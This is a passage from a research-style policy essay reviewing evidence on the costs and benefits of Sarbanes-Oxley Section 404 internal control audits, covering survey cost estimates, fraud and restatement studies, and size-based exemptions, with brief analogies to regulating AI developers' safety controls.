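However, small companies already paid disproportionately high audit fees before the Act, according to *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, a brief from the nonprofit research organization RAND. In 2004, companies worth less than $75 million paid a median of 1.14 percent of revenue in audit fees if they reported on their controls and 0.79 percent if they did not. For a company with revenue of $50 million, the difference is $175,000 a year. Companies worth more than $1 billion paid 0.13 percent, according to Fox News, so most of the gap between small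 and large companies was not due to Section 404.

The first year costs more because the company has to document its processes and find and build missing controls, while the auditor has to learn the system. Many companies had never documented or systematically tested the controls they already had. In later years, the company and the auditor can update the previous year's work. For the smaller companies in the SEC survey, the cost fell from 0.79 percent of assets in the first year to 0.58 percent in the second, then stayed at about that level. AI developers that have never documented their safety procedures should also expect higher costs in the first year.

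### What the estimates leave out

The finance executives who answer these surveys also do the work and often want the rules relaxed, so they have a reason to exaggerate. The SEC was able to check their answers on total audit fees against public filings. Respondents reported an average of $1.76 million, and their filings showed $1.98 million, mainly because the filings define fees more broadly. The SEC also telephoned 500 randomly chosen companies to encourage them to respond, in case the original volunteers were those with the most to complain about. Among companies with a float of $100 million to $700 million, the volunteers and the telephoned group both reported an average cost of $1.04 million. These checks are reassuring, but nobody outside a company can verify how many hours its staff spent or what share of the audit fee to assign to controls.

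That share is hard to define. When an auditor inspects one invoice for both audits, any division of the cost is arbitrary. Without the control audit, the auditor might also have to check more transactions directly, so a company that gains an exemption may save less than it had attributed to the control audit.

The surveys probably understate the cost of management's attention. An hour of a chief financial officer's time is worth much more than $121, and no survey records the projects that executives postponed. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025), two accounting researchers who testified to a House subcommittee, argued that regulation has important indirect costs that may not depend on a company's size. If so, size-based exemptions would miss some of the companies that bear those costs.

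Fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies chose to have a control audit in 2024, according to the SEC, which suggests that most managers think an audit costs the company more than it is worth. In the 2009 survey, 73 percent of respondents said Section 404 had improved their controls, yet most of those who compared costs and benefits thought the costs were greater. But managers have little reason to count benefits to outside investors, and managers of companies with weak controls have the most to lose from an audit.

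### What stock prices showed

Stock prices could in principle capture all of these costs and benefits at once. If investors expected the Act to cost companies more than it was worth, share prices should have fallen when its passage became more likely. Zhang (2007), in *Economic Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, used the shares of foreign companies that did not trade in the United States to estimate how American shares would have moved without the Act. American shares did significantly worse than this estimate around the key legislative events. An early version of the study put the loss at about $1.4 trillion.

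Leuz (2007), in *Was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 Really This Costly?*, objected that other news was moving prices at the same time. WorldCom, for example, filed for bankruptcy nine days before the president signed the Act. Comparing American with foreign shares removes the effect of worldwide news, but not the effect of news about American companies. Rezaee and Jain, in a 2005 working paper that the SEC cites, found that share prices rose when events made the Act more likely to pass.

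The estimate's size is another reason to doubt it. If 8,000 companies each spent $2.9 million a year on Section 404 forever, the present value at a 5 percent discount rate would be about $460 billion, a third of the supposed loss. Investors in 2002 had little reason to expect even that much, since in 2003 the SEC was still forecasting $91,000 per company.

Zhang's second test is more convincing. When the SEC postponed Section 404, some companies received a longer delay than others only because their fiscal years ended on different dates. General market news should have affected both groups alike. The SEC reports that the smallest companies gained 1.3 percent in value if they received the longer delay. For a company with the median value of $22 million, that is about $290,000, which is plausible given the survey figures. Among larger companies, with a median value of $509 million, the difference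 was not statistically significant.

### Did the Act keep companies private?

The libertarian magazine *Reason* (2025) argues that the Act pushed companies toward private equity funds, which now hold roughly $3 trillion in investments, and so shut ordinary investors out of the gains. In June 2025, the chair of a House subcommittee asked whether the Act's heaviest provisions were "merely discouraging companies from ever going public" (Ho, *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*).

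Some evidence for this comes from small companies. According to Fox News, RAND researchers concluded in 2006 that higher costs had led more small public companies to go private. A 2014 study by Bova and colleagues, which GAO reviewed, found that some smaller private companies sold themselves to a public company because of the cost of listing and complying with the Act.

But the Act is a poor explanation for the overall decline. The number of listed US companies peaked at more than 8,000 in 1996, and much of the fall to roughly 4,000 came before Congress passed the Act. Since 2012, most newly listed companies have been exempt from the control audit for up to five years. If the audit had been the main obstacle, listings should have recovered, but they rose in 2013, declined for several years, rose again in 2020 and 2021, and then fell sharply.

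Some studies found that the 2012 law encouraged listings. Cheng (2023) estimated that eligible companies were about 33 percent more likely to complete an offering after publicly filing for one. But the law also let companies file confidentially, disclose less about executive pay and provide two years of audited accounts instead of three. GAO concludes that nobody can isolate the effect of the audit exemption. A study of venture-backed companies suggested that causes other than regulation may matter more.

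The control audit is also a small part of the cost of going public. Underwriters commonly charge 7 percent of the money raised in a mid-sized offering, or $7 million on $100 million. That would cover GAO's median fee increase for about 30 years. The same increase would be much harder on a company worth $22 million, but a company that small would be exempt from the audit.

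## What comparisons across companies show about misstatement and fraud

Control audits are worth their cost only if they make published accounts more reliable or warn investors about unreliable ones. To test whether they do, researchers compare companies that reported material weaknesses with companies that reported none. They ask whether the first group has less reliable accounts, and whether the weaknesses were reported before or after the problems with the accounts.

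### Weak controls and unreliable estimates

Much of the early research looked at accruals, the entries a company makes before it receives or pays cash. Suppose a company sells $10 million of goods on credit in December and expects to collect $9.5 million. If it collects only $8 million the next year, the accrual was wrong by $1.5 million. Researchers compare a company's accruals with its cash flows in the previous, current and following years, and treat whatever the cash flows do not explain as error. A company has low accrual quality if this error varies widely from year to year.

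Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Accruals quality and internal control over financial reporting*, studied 705 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness between August 2002 and November 2005. These companies generally estimated their accruals poorly, and the cash they expected did not arrive. The link between material weaknesses and poor estimates came mainly from weaknesses that affected the whole company. One likely reason is that an auditor can make up for a weakness in one account by checking that account more closely, but cannot recheck everything at a company with too few competent accountants.

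Doyle and colleagues found the link for weaknesses that companies disclosed under Section 302, the executives' certification, but not for those disclosed under Section 404, which complicates the case for Section 404. *Measuring Internal Control via Sarbanes-Oxley Act Samples* (2021), a review from the Taiwanese university NYCU, points out that the companies reporting under Section 404 were larger and financially stronger. This makes the two groups hard to compare. Outside auditors may also have reported smaller flaws that managers would not have disclosed.

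*The effect of SOX internal control deficiencies and their remediation* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2008) also found noisier accruals at companies with reported control problems. The accruals were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, which suggests honest mistakes, because managers who manipulate accounts usually want to show higher profits.

Companies with weak controls are often small, growing fast or short of money, and such companies have trouble estimating accruals whatever their controls. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues dealt with this by following companies over time. When auditors confirmed that a company had repaired its weakness, its accrual quality rose relative to companies that had not repaired theirs. When the audit opinion on a company's controls changed from one year to the next, the company's accrual quality changed in the same direction. This is stronger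 evidence than a comparison between companies, because a company's industry and size change little in a year. But other things may change along with the controls. *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan's 2014 review of more than 120 studies, notes that companies repairing their controls also change managers and directors and hire better-qualified finance chiefs.

### Fraud by top managers

Many accountants doubted that weak controls would have anything to do with fraud by executives, because executives can override controls. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017) tested for a link in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*. The 2015 version of their paper covers 14,093 audit opinions on controls for fiscal years ending between November 2004 and December 2007. Auditors reported a material weakness in 1,488 of these opinions, or about 11 percent.

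Donelson and colleagues then looked for frauds that came to light within three years of each opinion. They counted shareholder lawsuits over accounting that ended in a settlement, and enforcement actions by the SEC or the Department of Justice that alleged intent. Of the 127 cases they found, more than 90 percent named the chief executive or the chief financial officer. They included only frauds revealed at least a week after the opinion, and the median gap was 464 days, so the auditors were probably not reacting to a fraud they already knew about.

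One study paired 1,406 opinions that reported a weakness with opinions on similar companies that never reported one. Fraud later came to light after 2.49 percent of the opinions with a weakness and 0.92 percent of the others, or about 35 cases against 13. In a regression on the full sample, a fraud revelation was 1.24 percentage points more likely after a reported weakness, compared with an average chance of 1.6 percent.

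An adverse opinion is therefore a real but weak signal of fraud. More than 97 percent of the companies that received one had no fraud revealed in the next three years. The American Accounting Association (2017) emphasized that auditors had reported weaknesses before 36 of the 127 frauds. But investors had received no such warning before the other 91.

The whole association with fraud came from company-wide weaknesses, such as an accounting department without enough trained staff, poor control over unusual ledger entries, or a missing internal audit function. Weaknesses confined to one account or process did not predict fraud. Auditors had reported a weakness during 27 of the frauds, but only five of those frauds took place in the area where the auditor had found the weakness. An executive can invent revenue without a loophole in the sales process if nobody at the company is competent and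 independent enough to stop him.

Donelson and colleagues found that reported control weaknesses predicted accounting frauds already under way, but not frauds that began later or misleading statements outside the accounts. This supports the idea that weak controls create an opportunity for fraud. If they were instead a symptom of careless or dishonest managers who would commit fraud under any system, reported weaknesses should have predicted all three. With so few frauds, though, a statistical test could easily miss a modest link.

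Another possibility is that reporting a weakness attracts lawyers and investigators, who then find frauds that would have stayed hidden at other companies. Only three of the 36 legal complaints mentioned the reported weakness, and dropping those cases did not change the result. The researchers also calculated a score that uses unusual accruals and sales growth to flag likely manipulation, whether or not anyone has discovered it. The score averaged 1.41 at companies with weaknesses and 0.60 at matched companies. This check is less convincing because honest errors at a badly controlled company also produce unusual accruals.

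A later clean opinion did not rule out fraud either. In 18 of 35 cases, the company received a favorable opinion on its controls before the fraud came out, and those frauds took longer to surface than the rest. Donelson and colleagues suggest that managers may have done enough to satisfy the auditor without fully fixing the weakness.

### How often a warning came first

*How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) examined companies that had restated their accounts and that had weak controls at the time of the original error. Only 32.4 percent of them had reported a material weakness in the control reports that accompanied the faulty accounts. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and the share that reported a weakness fell over time.

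Larger companies, companies that needed to raise money and clients of the largest audit firms were less likely to report their weaknesses. So were companies that paid their auditor more for services other than the audit, which suggests that the conflict of interest Congress tried to limit remained. Companies were more likely to report a weakness if they were in poor financial health, had a history of control problems, had recently changed auditors or managers, or had an auditor who put in more effort.

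These figures probably make the audits look worse than they are. Rice and Weber studied only companies that had misstated their accounts, so the sample leaves out every company that reported a weakness and fixed it before any misstatement occurred. Rice and Weber caution that the results may not apply to companies that never restate. Hindsight also affects the figures, because an auditor who learns of a material error will usually conclude that the controls were weak, even if they had looked reasonable at the time.

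The Center for Audit Quality's later study, *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, examined 5,793 restatements from 2013 to 2022 and found that the weaknesses managers disclosed did not predict restatements. Adverse control reports generally came after the restatements, too late to serve as warnings. This finding is more credible because the Center is the audit firms' own association and has no reason to play down the value of control reports.

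Feng and Li reached a more favorable result in a 2010 study that Donelson and colleagues cite. Even after they removed cases in which the restatement itself had led to the adverse report, companies with weaknesses restated more than twice as often as others. The two findings cover different years, and adverse reports were more common in the earlier period. According to Coates and Srinivasan, auditors found controls ineffective at 16.9 percent of the companies they examined in 2005 but 2.4 percent in 2010.

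### Weaknesses that nobody reported

Researchers can see only the weaknesses that companies and auditors disclose. A company with bad controls and a clean report ends up in the comparison group with companies whose controls are good. Suppose, for example, that 300 of 1,000 companies have weak controls and 10 percent of them misstate their accounts, compared with 4 percent of the other 700. Only 100 of the weak companies report a weakness. A researcher will find misstatements at 10 percent of those 100 companies and at 5.3 percent of the remaining 900. The measured gap is 4.7 percentage points instead of the true 6.

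In this example, only 10 of the 30 companies with weak controls that misstated their accounts had given a warning, which is close to what Rice and Weber found. Reported weaknesses can therefore identify riskier companies, even though most misstatements occur without a warning.

The bias can also exaggerate the gap, because auditors find weaknesses most easily where they have already found errors. Suppose 20 percent of the 100 companies that report a weakness misstate their accounts, as do 5 percent of the 200 that have a weakness but don't report it. Together they still produce 30 misstatements, but the measured gap grows to almost 16 percentage points. Without knowing how auditors come to report a weakness, nobody can tell whether a particular study overstates or understates the gap.

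For the same reason, the fall in adverse opinions from 16.9 to 2.4 percent does not show that controls improved that much. Rice and Weber found that companies with existing weaknesses became less likely to report them. In 2015 Jeanette Franzel, a PCAOB board member, asked academics to investigate whether auditors were finding and disclosing all material weaknesses. Her request prompted *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk* (2017), a doctoral dissertation at Duke University.

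### Penalties for giving a warning

Companies would have a reason to look for weaknesses and report them if they were punished for staying silent. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, examined what happened after 659 companies restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses before announcing the restatement, according to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015).

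Penalties were more likely for the companies that had given a warning, though the difference was smaller for SEC sanctions than for other penalties. Rice and colleagues' explanation is that managers who have reported a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they did not know about it, while managers who certified that their controls were effective can say that the error surprised them too. Companies that gave a warning may also have had more serious problems, which could explain some of the difference.

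Reporting a weakness is costly even if no misstatement follows. Coates and Srinivasan cite studies in which investors reacted badly to such reports and companies then paid more to borrow and to raise equity. Lenders also relied less on the company's accounting figures in their loan terms and more on collateral and credit ratings. These reactions show that investors and lenders find the reports informative, but the reactions also give managers a motive to persuade themselves and their auditor that a flaw is only a significant deficiency.

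Rice and colleagues call for stricter enforcement. According to a release from the American Accounting Association, they argue that federal law already forbids untrue statements about material facts, including false claims that controls are effective. They concede that stricter enforcement would be difficult because judging controls involves so much discretion. A law requiring AI developers to report flaws in their safety controls could create the same incentive if developers that report a flaw face more liability than those that never looked for one.

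### The fall in restatements

Supporters of control audits often point out that restatements have become much rarer. The table combines counts from several publications whose methods differ somewhat, so small differences between years mean little. The 2005 and 2006 figures come from a study by Susan Scholz reported in the Journal of Accountancy, and the 2013 and 2022 figures come from that journal's *Financial restatements drop a good sign for reporting quality*. The 2021 figure is from Accounting Today's *2021 broke downward trend on restatements*, the 2023 figure is from Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* (2024), and the last two are from Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* on 2025.

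| Year | Restatements |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 1,600 |
| 2006 | 1,784 |
| 2013 | 858 |
| 2021 | about 1,500 |
| 2022 | 402 |
| 2023 | 430 |
| 2024 | 477 |
| 2025 | 391 |

Restatements jumped in 2021 because new SEC guidance changed the accounting for warrants issued by special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that list on an exchange to merge with a private business. The jump had little to do with controls. More than 1,000 SPACs had to restate, compared with only 13 in 2025.

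A restatement occurs only if a company makes an error, someone finds it, and the company decides it is large enough to require a formal correction. The count falls if any of these steps becomes less common. There were fewer than 1,000 restatements in 2004, and the number nearly doubled over the next two years, just as the first control audits took place. This was probably because the new scrutiny uncovered old errors, not because companies had become that much worse at accounting. The count for 2025 is 78 percent below the 2006 peak but only about 60 percent below the 2004 level.

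The number of public companies has also fallen, but only by about 15 percent over two decades, which explains little of the decline. The Center for Audit Quality's *What ten years of restatement trends tell us* (2024) attributes part of the decline to new standards that simplified accounting and to the 2013 revision of the COSO framework.

Companies have some choice about how to correct an error. If the error is material to accounts already published, the company must tell investors not to rely on those accounts (a "Big R" restatement). For a smaller error, it can revise the old figures in its next report without that notice (a "little r" restatement). *Restatements* (2022), a post on a corporate law website, describes a warning that year from Paul Munter, the SEC's acting chief accountant, that some companies' analyses seemed biased toward finding errors immaterial.

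Serious ("Big R") restatements, in which a company must reissue its accounts, have not declined as steadily. Their share of all restatements fell from 28 percent in 2013 to 18 percent over seven years, then climbed to 38 percent in 2022. In the first ten months of 2024, 140 US companies, excluding SPACs, had to reissue their accounts, a nine-year high, according to Zank (2024).

Less enforcement could also mean that fewer errors are discovered. The SEC began 10 accounting and auditing enforcement actions in 2025, 68 percent fewer than the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*.

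In 2025, restatements fell among the smallest category of filers, most of which are exempt from the control audit, while the largest category's share of the total rose to 25.5 percent, its highest since 2019. If control audits had caused the latest decline, restatements should instead have fallen most among the large companies that undergo them. One year of data is weak evidence, especially as the SPAC wave was still receding.

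The evidence of improvement is better for how long errors last. By 2022, the average restatement covered only about a year of accounts, and 46 percent of restatements affected only quarterly figures not yet audited. Companies seem to be catching errors earlier, and control audits and better software could both have contributed.

Restatements also provide little evidence about fraud, which was involved in only 3 percent of all restatements from 2013 to 2022 and 7 percent of Big R restatements.

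### Who uncovers fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets, all of which led to shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to work out who first revealed the problem.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
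| Employees | 17% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

Stock analysts, short sellers, law firms and others accounted for the rest. The classification required judgment. For example, Dyck and colleagues credited the Enron case to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, although most people think of an employee, Sherron Watkins, as the whistleblower. The data include only frauds that became public. If an auditor persuaded a company to correct false figures before publication, the case would not appear, so auditors may do more than their 10 percent share suggests.

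Employees learn about fraud through their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it. But among the whistleblowing employees who gave their names, 82 percent said that they were fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities as a result. Financial rewards make employees more likely to come forward. People who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers, and such cases are common in healthcare. Employees uncovered 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent in others. The study found no evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley's protections for employees had any effect.

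Auditors have weaker incentives to expose fraud. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who did not, and they did not gain significantly more business elsewhere.

The share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6 percent to 24 percent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Coates and Srinivasan list this among the improvements that followed the Act, but control audits can hardly have caused it, since the sample ends in 2004 and the first control audits covered fiscal years ending in mid-November 2004 or later. Dyck and colleagues attribute the rise to an October 2002 auditing standard that gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. The collapse of Arthur Andersen had also shown the other firms that missing a fraud could destroy them.

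### What the research has established so far

Coates and Srinivasan concluded in a 2014 review that financial reporting had improved since the Act, but that research had not shown how much of the improvement the Act had caused. Congress applied the Act to all large public companies at once, so researchers had no comparable group of companies without it. Stock exchanges also changed their rules at about the same time, and investors had become more suspicious. Some of the improvement reflected a change in how managers reached their profit targets, because they manipulated accruals less after 2002 but some turned to real business decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending. The review reached no conclusion on whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs.

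Coates and Srinivasan found studies of narrower groups more convincing, including studies of companies just above and below the exemption thresholds. Altamuro and Beatty examined banks, which had to report on their controls about a decade before other companies. After those rules took effect, the amounts that banks set aside for bad loans matched their later losses more closely. This is direct evidence that control reporting can improve an estimate that depends on judgment, at least in an industry that is already closely supervised.

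The benefits of control audits may not last. In *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control*, Schroeder and Shepardson judged controls by the quality of quarterly figures, which auditors do not audit. Control audits improved controls at first, but after the PCAOB relaxed the standard in 2007, controls at audited companies worsened relative to those at other companies. Fees also fell after the change, so companies may have saved money partly by getting a less effective audit.

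The PCAOB staff's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) reports that about 3 percent of companies a year had a serious ("Big R") restatement between 2005 and 2024. In 29 percent of these cases, the company had changed auditors within the previous year, while only 11 percent of all companies change auditors in a given year. These averages imply that about 8 percent of companies with a new auditor had a Big R restatement, compared with about 2.4 percent of the rest. Companies in trouble change auditors more often, which explains some of the gap. But a new auditor may also notice errors that its predecessor had accepted for years, and it has less reason to defend them.

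## What size-based exemptions reveal

Studies of Sarbanes-Oxley as a whole lack a comparison group of similar companies outside the law. Section 404 provides one, because the SEC at first let companies with a public float below $75 million postpone compliance. The share price on one day of the year could decide whether a company qualified. A company with 10 million shares held by outsiders could postpone at $7.40 a share but not at $7.60. Companies this close to the threshold should be alike on average, so if their audit fees or errors diverge once the rule takes effect, the rule is the likely cause. This is closer to a controlled trial than comparing companies that reported weaknesses with companies that did not.

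Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. Too few companies have floats very close to the $75 million line, so researchers widen the band, for example to floats between $25 million and $125 million, and adjust for size. They also have to allow for companies whose compliance doesn't match their side of the line, since a company that has crossed it must keep complying until its float falls well below $75 million. Suppose 20 percent of companies just below the line comply, 90 percent of those just above it do, and audit fees are 35 percent higher above the line. Crossing the line changes the status of only 70 percent of companies, so the estimated effect of complying is a fee increase of 35 ÷ 0.7, or 50 percent.

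What such a comparison measures depends on the period:

| Period | Exempt companies | Companies that must comply fully | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2004 to late 2007 | No Section 404 duties | Management's assessment and control audit | Both requirements together |
| From late 2007 | Management's assessment | Management's assessment and control audit | The control audit alone |

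### Both requirements together

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) is the best-known study of the early period. It compares US companies with floats above and below $75 million, and its US results show the combined effect of management's assessment and the control audit. It also uses a separate rule that let foreign companies with floats under $700 million delay the auditor's report, which helps isolate the effect of the outside audit.

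The package was expensive. Iliev reported in an early version of the paper, quoted by the forensic accounting firm Sequence Inc., that audit fees effectively doubled. Other researchers found a similar average increase, 91 percent, for companies that had their first control audit in 2006.

Iliev also found that Section 404 made reported earnings more conservative. Managers who want to inflate profits usually do it through optimistic estimates, such as assuming that nearly every customer will pay. Companies that had to comply used such estimates less, which is evidence that the law restrained earnings management. But conservative earnings can still be inaccurate, because a manager who fears the auditor may set aside too much for bad debts.

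Compliance reduced the market value of small companies, apparently because investors thought the costs exceeded any benefit from more cautious accounts. But Iliev measured the effect in the first years of compliance, when costs were highest and the demanding 2004 auditing standard applied. Some of the fall in value may also have come from investors learning about existing weaknesses, in which case the lower price benefited people about to buy the shares.

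*SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* (2018) used the same threshold to look for indirect effects on innovation. Companies subject to Section 404 produced fewer patents, and their patents received fewer citations. The effect was larger at companies that were short of money or faced a high risk of lawsuits, which is consistent with compliance taking funds and attention away from research. This result also reflects the full package of requirements, so it does not show how much innovation a company would regain by dropping only the outside audit.

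### What managers find on their own

In late 2007, managers of small companies had to start assessing their companies' internal controls, but the companies still didn't need a control audit. Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, used the staggered introduction of the rules from 2003 to 2008 to compare management assessments with control audits. Small companies reported many more material weaknesses when they had their first control audit. But reports rose by a similar amount at companies where managers made their first assessment and the auditor examined only the accounts. For small companies, management's assessment seemed to reveal much of the same information at a far lower cost.

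A similar rise does not prove that managers search as well as auditors do, because the exempt companies may have had more weaknesses to find. If 40 percent of exempt companies and 30 percent of audited ones had a weakness, and 15 percent of each group reported one, the exempt companies would have caught three in eight and the audited companies half. Managers at exempt companies also had some outside help, because an auditor who finds a serious error in the accounts will tell management about it even without a control audit.

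*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examines the accounts of companies worth less than $150 million. After managers of the exempt companies began assessing controls, material misstatements and unusual accruals fell more at those companies than at small companies that had control audits. This supports management's assessment as a substitute for an audit, but the exempt companies may have been catching up with improvements that the audited companies had made three years earlier. The PCAOB also relaxed its standard in 2007, and research described earlier found that controls at audited companies then got relatively worse. Part of the exempt companies' apparent gain could therefore reflect a decline at the audited companies.

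Recent SEC figures suggest that managers of exempt companies often report weaknesses but seldom fix them. The middle column covers companies that generally have a float between $75 million and $700 million and revenue of at least $100 million. Most of them have a control audit, though newly listed companies may be exempt.

| | Float of $700 million or more | Middle group | Smallest companies, no control audit required |
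|---|---|---|---|
| Managers called controls ineffective, 2021–2024 | 5.2% | 15.7% | 41.8% |
| Of those with ineffective controls in 2024, share reporting them four years in a row | 11% | 30% | 69% |
| Accounts for the year later needed a serious ("Big R") restatement, 2021–2023 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

The restatement figures for the two smaller groups leave out emerging growth companies. Unlike the studies around the threshold, this table compares companies of very different sizes. A business with three accountants may know it needs a fourth but be unable to afford one, whoever audits it. Still, a weakness that stays open for four years has almost certainly been found and not fixed, and an adverse opinion from an outside auditor might put more pressure on the board to pay for the repair.

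The gap in restatements between the two smaller groups is surprisingly small, given how much their controls appear to differ. The SEC points out that many of the smallest companies have little or no revenue, so they have fewer complicated sales to record incorrectly. Some errors may also go undiscovered because nobody tests the controls.

Among companies that do have a control audit, the SEC found only two cases in four years in which management and the auditor disagreed about whether controls were effective. This is limited evidence of how good managers are at finding weaknesses, because each side tells the other what it has found before either reports.

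### What the outside audit adds

McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited tried to isolate the effect of the control audit at companies with a float between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. They estimated that complying companies paid 50 percent more in audit fees. From 2007, exempt companies also had to report on their controls, so the quality of the reports could be compared. Weaknesses that managers reported without a control audit predicted restatements just as well as weaknesses reported with one. The researchers found no evidence that the control audit made the accounts more reliable.

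The estimate of internal costs is harder to believe. Overhead expenses were 25 percent higher at complying companies. For a company with $20 million of overhead, that would be $5 million a year, several times the total cost of Section 404 that companies of this size reported in the SEC's survey. The estimate probably also reflects other differences between the companies.

*Integration of Internal Control and Financial Statement Audits* (Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson, 2019) reports a more troubling result. Using data from 2007 to 2013, it compares small companies that had both their internal controls and their accounts audited with those that had only their accounts audited. Material misstatements were more likely at the companies with both audits, and their accruals looked less reliable. One explanation is that auditors who wrongly conclude that the controls work do too little direct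 checking of the accounts.

The hypothetical manufacturer from the earlier section shows how large this effect could be. Its auditor wants no more than a 5 percent chance that $5 million of false invoices goes undetected. If the controls would miss the error half the time, the auditor should pick 18 dollars at random and examine the invoices that contain them. An auditor who believes the controls would miss it only 10 percent of the time needs just six picks. If the controls would actually miss it half the time, the six picks would then miss it 45 percent of the time, so the overall risk is about 22 percent, which is higher than if the auditor had never tested the controls.

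Bhaskar and colleagues' finding warrants caution for two reasons. Companies with control audits are larger, and their business may be more complicated in ways that the statistics do not capture. Control audits may also uncover errors that would have stayed hidden at other companies, which would raise the number of known misstatements. This second objection does not apply to accruals, because researchers calculate them from published figures whether or not anyone has discovered an error. The study is reasonable evidence that a poor control audit can do harm, but weaker evidence that control audits are harmful in general.

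The SEC's 2020 rule provided a newer test by exempting most companies with revenue under $100 million from the control audit. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019; working paper last revised in 2024) compared these companies with others just above the revenue limit, before and after the change. Few of the newly exempt companies kept the audit voluntarily. The researchers found no increase in material weaknesses, misstatements or unusual accruals compared with the companies still required to have it.

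This is the best evidence that small companies can drop the audit safely, since it reflects modern software and two decades of experience, but it doesn't rule out a moderate decline in reporting quality. If each group had 300 companies and 5 percent normally misstated their accounts, the rate in the exempt group would have to rise to about 8.5 percent before the difference became statistically significant. Misstatements also take time to surface, and the SEC expects controls at newly exempt companies to weaken only gradually, because auditors tested them recently. Even a stable number of reported weaknesses wouldn't show that controls had held up, because managers may report fewer weaknesses when no auditor is checking.

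### Savings and losses in dollars

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, tried to estimate the exemption's benefits and costs in dollars for 2007 to 2014.

| Effect of the exemption | Total, 2007–2014 |
|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Lower operating performance at companies that did not repair their weaknesses | $719 million |
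| Delayed fall in market value at companies that did not disclose their weaknesses | $935 million |

The SEC reports that the researchers estimated the extra audit fee at an average of $73,165 a year. At that rate, $388 million equals the extra fees for about 5,300 yearly audits that companies avoided.

The $935 million is mostly a transfer of money between investors, so adding the two losses and concluding that the exemption cost four times what it saved would overstate the harm. The fall in share value would have happened anyway and was only delayed. Investors who bought the shares before the weakness came out paid too much, and the investors who sold to them gained the same amount. This is unfair to the buyers and may make others less willing to invest. The $719 million is a real loss, because poor controls can leave managers with wrong figures for inventory or costs, which lead to worse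 decisions.

The estimated saving is also incomplete because it leaves out the time a company's staff spend helping the auditor test controls. In the SEC's 2009 survey, executives attributed about half of all Section 404 costs to the outside audit, or roughly 1.8 times the control audit's share of the fee. At that ratio, the exempt companies saved about $690 million, almost as much as the operating loss. The survey covered larger companies and relied on executives' own estimates, so the ratio may be wrong for small ones, but it is enough to show that the saving could be larger or smaller than the loss.

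The loss estimate is also uncertain because Ge and colleagues had to infer which companies had undisclosed control weaknesses. If they wrongly included companies that were struggling for other reasons, they attributed too much of the poor performance to bad controls.

All exempt companies save on audit fees, but only the minority that leave serious weaknesses unrepaired suffer the operating losses. An ideal rule would require audits only for that minority, but regulators cannot reliably identify these companies without testing their controls. A high share of small companies report ineffective controls year after year, so a regulator could partly solve the problem by requiring an outside audit after, say, two consecutive reports of this kind. However, that rule would give managers another reason to report that their controls were effective when they were not.

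### Companies that stayed small

A size limit gives companies just below it a reason not to grow. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, found that some companies kept their float under $75 million while the SEC was postponing Section 404. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares that outsiders held and disclosed more bad news.

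*A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance*, by Nondorf, Singer and You, found that companies near the threshold temporarily lowered their market value in the quarters that determined whether they had to comply. Some did it by reporting lower earnings, so a rule meant to make accounts more reliable led them to distort their accounts. There was also some evidence of insider trading.

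This behavior also complicates studies that rely on the threshold, because some companies are below it by choice rather than by chance. Researchers can reduce the problem by sorting companies by their float before the rule existed. For earnings, the bias probably works against Iliev's finding. If exempt companies were understating their profits to stay small, companies above the threshold should have looked less conservative by comparison, but he found that they looked more conservative.

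Economists can also use this avoidance to estimate what a rule costs. Suppose a company with a float of $78 million borrows money to buy back $4 million of its shares and get below the threshold. If the extra debt costs the company $300,000, it must expect the rule to cost more than that. When many companies do the same, they bunch just below the threshold, and the amount of bunching indicates how much they will spend to avoid the rule. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found such bunching at three thresholds between 1992 and 2018, mostly among companies that replaced equity with debt.

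Ewens and colleagues estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1 percent of its market value. The control audit is only one of these rules, so it alone costs much less. They also concluded that regulation explains only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies.

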